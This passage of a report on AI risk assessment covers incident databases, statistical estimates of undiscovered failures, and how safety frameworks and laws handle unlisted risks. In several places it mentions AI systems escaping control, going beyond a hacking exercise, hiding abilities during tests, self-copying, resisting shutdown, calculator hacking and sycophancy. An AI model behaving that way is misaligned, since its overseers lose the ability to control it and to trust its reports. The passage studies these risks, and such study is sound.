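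Analysts also need to know how many people use each product. If one model has 40 reports from 100 million users and another has 10 from 5 million, the second has five times as many reports per user. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports can't show the size of a risk without usage figures, which AI companies seldom publish in enough detail.

The short list of reportable events in their proposal is another list written in advance, so it may not cover a new kind of failure. The voluntary tier and regular revisions of the list should help, but people usually under-report to voluntary systems. Regulators would have to choose between missing some new failures and reading many useless reports.

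### What incident databases contain

Some laws now require developers to report a narrow range of incidents, but news-based databases are still the main public record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the largest. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in 2026, drawn from articles that volunteers submit, mostly ones they happen to have read, and editors review. The database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had 9,218 incidents.

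The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automatic selection process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents and hazards, discarding the great majority as unrelated.

These databases include failures that a test of the model alone would probably miss. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and recorded the main failure in each. In 779 incidents (59%), the main failure was in how people had deployed or governed the system, and in only 196 (15%) was it in the model's own behaviour. Most of the rest were deliberate misuse. In one example of a deployment failure, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps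 for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Testing could have shown how often the detector made such mistakes, but not that nobody would check an alert before the police acted. The percentages are tentative because the researchers agreed only moderately well when they first labelled the type of failure.

### How the databases select

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must meet six conditions to be included in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases met each condition, only one in 64 would be included.

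A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user has a good chance of being reported, especially if the conversation spreads online. A report is very unlikely when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because no single victim can afford to pursue the harm and journalists may never hear of it.

Several measurements show how uneven the record is:

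- **Place.** The United States accounts for 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection, compared with 6.5% for the United Kingdom and 5.9% for China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Americans may use more AI than most people, but they are only about 4% of the world's population.
- **Contributors.** Just 123 named people supplied 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database.
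- **Companies' silence.** Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that only 5.8% of new incidents in that database had an official response from a developer or deployer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked 1,901 incidents against the filings that the companies involved had made to the American securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of them.

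Companies have a legal reason to say little about their AI failures. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a frank internal account of a failure would be useful to a claimant's lawyer. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but says that after eight years they mostly haven't.

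The selection also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay level while the true number rises.

### A count that points the wrong way

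Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a count of recorded incidents can be by comparing it with an estimate of what happened. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and at how often the chatbot encouraged such harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
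| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, yet the estimated rate of bad responses fell by almost half. More people received bad responses because many more people were having these conversations.

The estimates are rough and probably too high. They combine OpenAI's figure for how many users show signs of suicidal planning with its models' results on especially challenging conversations. They assume that the models do equally badly in ordinary conversations and that other companies' chatbots do as badly as OpenAI's. But even if the 2025 figure is 100 times too high, there were 40,000 bad responses, compared with 12 entries. Most of those conversations presumably didn't end in injury, which is one reason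 they never became news, but they still count as failures for someone looking for faults in the model.

### From an incident to a test or a question

To turn an incident into a test, testers have to decide what general fault it illustrates. In the Excel case, the fault might be taking a destructive action when the request is unclear. Testers could write ambiguous requests to delete emails, photographs or customer records, and pass the model if it asks what the user means or makes a backup first. If they tested only Excel macros, the developer could fix the model's behavior there and leave the same fault elsewhere.

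Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful four-part template for forecasting questions: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The Excel case could become "Among people who ask a chatbot for code that deletes data, how many lose data they meant to keep in 2027?" They also suggest checking how many past incidents almost fit the question. If a question covers only teenagers and most similar cases involve adults, it is probably too narrow.

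The Excel question is clear, but nobody outside the companies could resolve it. A writer could instead ask whether the AI Incident Database will list at least five such cases in 2027. That would be easy to resolve, but the answer would depend heavily on what journalists found interesting.

Turning real incidents into new tests takes time. Where both dates are known, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database lists it, and the gap was more than 485 days for a quarter of incidents. Someone must then notice the pattern and write the test, by which time users may well have moved on to a newer version of the model. Companies that monitor their own users can respond much faster, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days.

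Even after a failure happens, a company may not add it to its list of risks. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, 1,049 were of a kind that the company had not previously disclosed to investors as a risk. The company's next filing covered only 9% of those. Because these lists are written for investors, a company may leave out a harm that costs it nothing, so its testers may have learned more than the filings suggest.

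### When the first incident is the catastrophe

According to McGregor, people in aviation treat the first time something bad happens as a chance to learn. This works when the damage is limited. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, for example, led to better drug laws. But waiting for incidents fails for the most serious dangers, because there might be no second chance if an AI system helped someone start a devastating pandemic or permanently escaped human control.

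One reply is that disasters usually follow near misses, which people can study without anyone being hurt. American pilots and air traffic controllers must report near collisions. The OECD's database has a category for hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, and had 5,312 of them in 2026. The test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise and affected real organisations could be studied in the same way.

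How much warning near misses give depends on how often they turn into disasters. If one in 300 does, the chance of a disaster among the first ten is only about 3%. If one in three does, the chance of a disaster among the first three is 70%. Aviation has a long record from which to estimate this ratio, but there is no such record for AI systems escaping control. Near misses also give warning only if people recognise them, which is hard if the model conceals what it did.

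The other reply is to release a model to a small group first. OpenAI did this with the long-running model whose unexpected failures appeared during limited internal use. A small release can catch common failures while few people are exposed to them, but it provides much less information about rare ones. Even after 10,000 uses without a particular failure, its rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

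Some dangers may not appear in a small release, such as those that need a determined attacker or thousands of interacting agents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly after release and cause unforeseen kinds of incident. Near misses and limited releases therefore only partly answer the objection. If a catastrophe would come without warning signs, people have to anticipate it or rely on precautions that don't depend on knowing how it would happen.

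### Harms that nobody complains about

Some users enjoy the behaviour that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the model seemed to have actually distorted the user's beliefs. The share was well below average when the model seemed to have distorted the user's value judgements or actions, which suggests that people object to some of these harms once they have happened. A search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens would miss most of the contented users, including many whom GPT-4o flattered.

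In other cases the victim isn't the user. One person had ChatGPT polish a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. OpenAI's judges found the conversation only because the sender's pleas looked like distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. A calmer fraudster would have shown no distress and been satisfied with the help. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls they went to school with. The girls had never used the app, so its records would contain no complaint from them. The case came to light because the pictures spread around the school.

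People may also not know they have been harmed. Someone turned down for a loan by an AI system usually can't see how it treated other applicants. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can grow over months without any single message breaking a rule. Jiao and colleagues warn that such slow, private harms rarely produce an event anyone would report.

To find these harms, researchers have to approach people who haven't complained. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to detect harms too private or widespread to show up as incidents. A developer could also have judges read a random sample of conversations, including those where the user seemed happy, and could ask some users a few months later how the advice turned out.

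## Can anyone estimate the failures still missing from the list?

Testers can estimate how much more they would find with the same kind of testing, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the failures that such testing would never reveal. Those estimates depend on human judgement, and experiments since the 1970s have found that people who look at a list of possible failures underestimate the probability of failures that the list leaves out.

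### The car that won't start

Kaplan and Garrick answered critics of nuclear risk analysis by adding a category called "other" and proposing to estimate its probability. Three years earlier, in 1978, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had tested how well people make such estimates, in an experiment they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, delaying its driver by at least a minute.

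The full tree had six branches, plus a seventh category for all other problems. The branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree with three branches missing. Both groups' instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

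If people allow for what is missing, the share of a deleted branch should move to "other". Students with the full tree gave 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to "other". Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. The experiment had similar results with a different pruned tree and with professional mechanics:

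| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among students who saw the first pruned tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall, so an incomplete list may make the whole system look safer.

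The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. But in their data the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. This comparison is rough because only 29 mechanics took part.

The "consistent answer" comes from people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that at least one group was wrong but doesn't establish the true share of "other".

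### Why "other" gets too little

Slovic and colleagues blamed availability, the habit of judging something likely if examples come easily to mind. People may also be unsure where a cause belongs, and might count a starting-system fault as a battery problem if the tree has no branch for the starting system. More charitably, they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested all three explanations and found evidence for availability and for ambiguity about where causes belong, but none for trust in the tree.

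The number of categories listed also affects the probabilities people assign. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people seemed to start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

Equal shares can't fully explain the students' answers about cars. Someone who knew nothing about cars and split the total evenly would give 57% to four of seven categories and 25% to one of four, a drop of 32 percentage points. The students clearly knew something about cars, yet their answers fell short of consistency by 33 points with one pruned tree and 38 with the other.

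One possible remedy is to list what "other" might contain. *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tried this with 32 men experienced in planning searches for lost people. They saw a map with a marked search area and estimated the chance that a missing hunter had left it. Half then considered five specific ways the hunter could have left, while the other half considered five parts of the search area.

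Planners who considered the ways out raised their estimate from 19% to 22%, while the others lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 26. The separate estimates for the five exits added up to 72% on average, nearly four times those planners' first estimate for all exits combined. The hunter was fictional, so nobody can say which estimate was most accurate. Listing possibilities can correct a reserve that is too small, but it can also make it too large. Hill suggests that half of a planning team could list ways out while the other half studies the search area.

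### When testers find nothing

Statistical methods avoid some of these biases because they use counts instead of impressions. The simplest is the rule of three, which gives the earlier 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean trials. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, or when p is about 3/n.

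After 100,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%, the same as the threshold in OpenAI's registered prediction about new kinds of misbehaviour. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would still produce 30,000 failures daily.

The rule also assumes that the testers would recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.006%. If they would never recognise a particular kind of failure, no number of clean trials puts any limit on how often it occurs.

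### Counting the kinds that appeared once

The Good–Turing estimator uses the failures that testers have found to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next case will be of a kind they haven't seen. The formula is simple:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

Suppose an audit of 10,000 conversations finds 12 kinds of failure that each appear exactly once. The missing mass, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure, is about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. If someone read the same 10,000 conversations in a random order, the last one would show a new kind of failure only if it contained one of those 12, because every other kind would already have appeared. The next conversation after the audit should have about the same chance.

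According to *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, Alan Turing developed these estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use them to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch is from a new species. In software testing, a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, and a "species" can be any distinct behaviour an input triggers. The expected wait for a new species is 1 divided by the missing mass, or about 833 conversations in the audit above.

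Good–Turing can also help when a fuzzer has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimator then gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. If every error would count as a new species, an error can't be more likely than a new species. Testers could try the same with an AI model by sorting all its replies, including harmless ones, into kinds of behaviour. If 40 kinds appeared only once in 10,000 replies, the chance of an unseen kind of failure in the next reply would be at most about 0.4%.

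Sorting failures into kinds is harder for conversations than for code. A fuzzer can automatically record which parts of a program an input has reached, but someone has to decide whether two strange replies are of the same kind. Suppose another analyst sorts the 12 single cases into three kinds of four. No kind now appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass falls from 0.12% to zero, although the conversations haven't changed.

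The estimate also measures frequency, not harm. The missing 0.12% could consist of trivial mistakes, or it could include one failure that kills people.

### Comparing two teams

Capture–recapture estimates how many failures exist in total. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With AI models, two teams of testers can search for failures separately and compare their lists.

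If one team finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, with 6 in common, the second team has found 30% of the first team's failures. If it also found 30% of all failures, the estimated total is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. Together the teams have found 29 different failures, so about 21 remain to be found.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Here is how the estimate changes when those assumptions fail:

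| Situation | True total | Found by each team | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 50 | 20 and 15 | 6 | 50 |
| The teams share a threat model | 50 | 20 and 15 | 12 | 25 |
| The teams divide the subjects between them | 50 | 20 and 15 | 2 | 150 |
| Some failures are much easier to notice | 100 | 26 and 26 | 17 | 40 |

Teams that share a threat model look in the same places, so they find many of the same failures and underestimate how many remain. In the table's example, they would conclude that only two failures remained, when the true number was 27.

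The last row shows that the estimate can be badly wrong even when the teams are independent. It uses the earlier invented example of 20 conspicuous failures and 80 subtle ones, where each team notices 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Together the two teams find 35 different failures. The method suggests that about five remain, but the actual number is 65, nearly all of them subtle.

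Small samples add uncertainty. The first estimate would be 60 if the teams had 5 failures in common instead of 6, and 43 if they had 7. Still, the result can be useful as a rough minimum. If two teams with similar training and the same threat model rarely find the same failures, they have probably missed many others.

### Samples from the wrong place

All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the sample, and a new ability breaks that assumption. If testers audit 10,000 conversations with a model that can only write text, their estimates barely apply to a later model that can also spend money.

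The problem can arise even without a new ability, as when OpenAI's simulation underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. At the simulated rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 would contain no cases about 18% of the time. Testers who saw no cases would have put the rate below 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the true figure. Williams and colleagues say that testers who replay real conversations must still collect a large enough sample and notice the misbehaviour in it. The three estimators help only with sample size, and only if the replay is realistic.

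Rare failures need enormous samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure even once, testers would need about 30 million conversations.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests that a model passes. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that is refused once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers measure each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply will show the behaviour they are worried about. A hundred refused prompts that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer are more worrying than a hundred that each had a one-in-a-billion chance, though both sets give a pass rate of 100%.

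The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set, typically of 100 to 1,000 prompts.
2. Use the ten highest values to work out how quickly the risk from the worst prompt grows as the number of prompts increases.
3. Extend that trend to the number of prompts expected after release.

The trend follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and the researchers estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest values. They based this form on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

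In an invented example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter when the number of prompts rises tenfold, and the power law says it will keep shrinking at that rate:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Approximate risk from the worst prompt |
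|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 50 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were within that range. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated it nearly three-quarters of the time.

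Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would indicate harmful help. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

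The method also worked for some behaviour that no user had asked for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues point out that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in real work.

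Many small risks can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

This is probably the best available answer to rare failures, but it doesn't help with unlisted ones. Someone has to name the behaviour and write a rule for detecting it before anyone can measure its elicitation probability. The forecasts also assume that prompts after release will resemble those in the test, though attackers may adapt to the model. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, while popular services handle billions of messages a day.

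### Reserving probability for something else

A forecaster who can't take a suitable sample can still reserve probability for "none of the above". This works best if the list is fixed in advance and a judge can tell what falls outside it. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the deadliest AI incident of 2027 will be of a kind missing from a published list of eight. They could then score these forecasts like any others.

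Past lists can provide a starting estimate of the share of failures missing from a new one. In the earlier comparison of AI incidents with companies' filings to investors, 55% of the incidents were of a kind the filings had not disclosed. A safety team may know of harms that the filings omit, so 55% may be too high for its own list, but the team should have a good reason before reserving only 5% for unlisted failures.

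Search planners use such a reserve in practice. According to Hill, they give each part of the search area a probability and put the remainder on the "rest of the world". When searchers check an area without finding the person, the planners update the reserve by Bayes' rule:

new reserve = old reserve ÷ (1 − d × a)

where a is the probability that the person was in the area searched, and d is the chance that the searchers would have found them if so. Suppose each search covers the whole marked area and has an even chance of finding someone who is there. A planner who starts with 20% on the rest of the world will reach 50% after two failed searches. One who starts with 5% will need five searches to pass 50%. Hill reports that the most common reason for a long delay in finding people is that they have left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

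The same calculation applies when engineers know that an AI system has failed and are looking for the cause. Each listed cause they rule out should raise the probability that the cause is unlisted. Before release, engineers don't know whether any failure exists, so a passed test should lower their estimate of the total risk. But it should also raise the share of the remaining risk that comes from unlisted failures.

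### When a new possibility appears

Bayes' rule is a way to update the probabilities of possibilities someone has already considered, but not to add a new one. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed keeping the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one is discovered. If fraud was three times as likely as faulty medical advice before the discovery, it should still be three times as likely afterwards.

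In that model, people behave as if their current list is complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome meaning "none of the above". Its example is a choice between an established medicine and a new one that has done better in trials. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has foreseen, which makes nine combinations, five involving something unforeseen. The paper's model also gives the unknown outcome a value, so a patient who dreads unforeseen effects might reasonably choose the older medicine.

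A discovery can make the remaining reserve smaller or larger, or leave it unchanged. Karni and Vierø note that explorers who mapped new parts of the Earth left less to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure opened up questions that biologists hadn't known to ask. Suppose a forecaster is estimating which kind of AI failure will cause the next major lawsuit, and then learns of a new kind:

| | Before | After, if little else seems undiscovered | After, if much more seems undiscovered |
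|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 45% | 45% | 36% |
| Cyberattack | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Faulty medical advice | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| The newly discovered failure | Not listed | 6% | 10% |
| Something else | 10% | 4% | 18% |

Both sets of new probabilities keep the old ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, so the rule doesn't determine which set the forecaster should choose. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) make this point in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* and propose an extra assumption to narrow down the revised probabilities.

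Philosophers disagree about whether the ratios should always stay fixed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in the limited cases its supporters describe but deny that rationality always requires it. They argue that a new idea can change how someone understands the old ones. For example, a tester might think ordinary and malicious users are equally likely to cause an agent's next serious failure. The tester then learns about prompt injection, in which a web page can hijack an agent working for an ordinary user. It seems reasonable to raise the probability for ordinary users and lower it for malicious ones, which changes the ratio.

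Roussos responds to similar counterexamples in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), arguing that people should first work out how the new possibility changes their set of possibilities, and only then assign probabilities. De Canson instead argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesian theory can handle new possibilities without a special rule.

A record of past discoveries can help a forecaster choose the size of the reserve, though none of these theories gives the right number. If auditors read 10,000 conversations a month and the number of kinds of failure seen only once falls from 50 to 10, they have some reason to shrink the reserve for that model. If the number returns to 50 with the next model, they should probably restore the reserve to its earlier size.

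## Do safety frameworks and laws require a search for unlisted risks?

Most safety frameworks and laws require developers to assess a short list of severe risks. Only the European Union's code of practice clearly calls for them to look for others as well. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and deciding what to do if they become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun turning them into law.

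### What the companies track

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Under research | Yes |
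| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their developers | Yes | Under research | Under research |
| Manipulation of people | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |

The companies' lists of risks overlap a great deal, but this is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks, and that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's. The lists may agree only because the companies looked for risks in the same places, as can happen when two teams of testers share a threat model.

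OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. Someone can identify a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. Tests can measure the abilities that would make it possible.
3. It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

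A failure that nobody has imagined can't meet the first two criteria. Slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on chatbots, would probably fail the last. OpenAI also keeps a second list of "research categories" for dangers that it can't yet measure well or that could weaken its other safeguards. These include models that hide their abilities during tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. The list is a sensible place for known dangers that lack a good test, but someone has to identify a danger before OpenAI can add it.

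Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, but does not require it to search for risks to add. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that states its selection criteria and covers at least the four thresholds in the policy, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

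Anthropic has changed the list several times. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development, and demoted a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". In March 2025, it split the AI development threshold in two and added another for help to state weapons programmes (Anthropic, 2026, version log).

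Tests for a listed risk can cover only part of it. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Its evaluations currently cover only AI research, which the company considers easier to assess and closer to current models' strengths. They would therefore miss a model that transformed weapons research but added little to AI research, even though such a model falls within the stated concern.

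The threshold's wording has also caused trouble. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026, it clarified that a steady rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. If human researchers' contribution halved and AI made up the difference, AI would be doing half the work, but this part of the threshold would not be met. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, but admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

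### How persuasion came back

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025, which left the forecasting question about its persuasion rating without an answer. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions across society. It continued to study persuasion and investigate influence operations, but outside the framework.

OpenAI took up the subject again a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May and said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. Its severity threshold is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion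 of damage from a single incident.

OpenAI divides the other three risks into tiers based on what a model can do, but it has no tiers for manipulation. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model over time. But this case shows that a law can make a company put a risk back on its list without producing a test for it.

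In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the older framework too, saying that the company needed a broader approach. The older framework still applied on 3 September, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks.

### The European code

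The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the main legal reason manipulation returned. Its safety chapter specifies the same four risks as OpenAI's newer document, and companies that sign the code must assess all four for their most advanced models.

The code also requires signatories to search for other risks. They start from broad types of harm, such as threats to public health, public security and fundamental rights, and list the risks that their model might pose. They must consider what they know about similar models, what they have learned from monitoring after release, and any serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse these risks and decide which are "systemic", roughly meaning that they come from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely.

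Signatories' evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities. This is the clearest requirement of its kind in any of these rules. However, the code treats such testing as a way to understand a systemic risk, so a company could do it separately for each risk it has already identified. A tester exploring cyberattacks might find an unrelated failure, but only by chance. The code also sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing.

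OpenAI's newer framework describes a search that draws on internal research, outside experts, governments and industry bodies, but the four risks it currently lists are the same four that the code specifies. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but if companies don't publish the candidates they rejected, outsiders can't tell a careful search from a brief one. The framework also doesn't mention open-ended testing, though it is only a public summary of OpenAI's procedures.

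Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The search for other risks therefore has legal backing, although regulators have had little time to show what kind of search they would accept as adequate.

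### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

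California's law doesn't require a search for unlisted risks. It defines a catastrophic risk by its scale, as OpenAI's newer framework does, and by a short list of ways the harm can happen. The risk counts only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a model's faulty advice on drug doses killed 60 patients, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition. The New York and Illinois laws take a similar approach, so they probably share this limit.

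The definition covers some failures that nobody has imagined, because "evading control" describes an outcome. If a model escaped in a way no one foresaw, the escape would still count. A list of outcomes therefore covers more than a list of causes of the same length, as long as the unforeseen failure leads to one of the listed outcomes.

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can confirm that it assessed every risk it promised to assess, but may have no say over which risks the company includes. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but specifies that the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could object if Anthropic didn't publish its criteria for choosing risks, but not if the criteria were poor.

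The lists of risks in company frameworks, laws and tests are also partly based on one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and European rules. Benchmark designers in turn draw on regulations and company policies, as in AIR 2024. If the first frameworks left out a risk, the laws and tests may therefore leave it out too, and the three will appear to confirm one another.

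Voluntary reporting can cover a wider range of incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports don't have to meet a legal definition of catastrophe, which makes them closer to the adverse event reports that doctors file. But no law obliges OpenAI to continue the scheme.

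### Declare and justify

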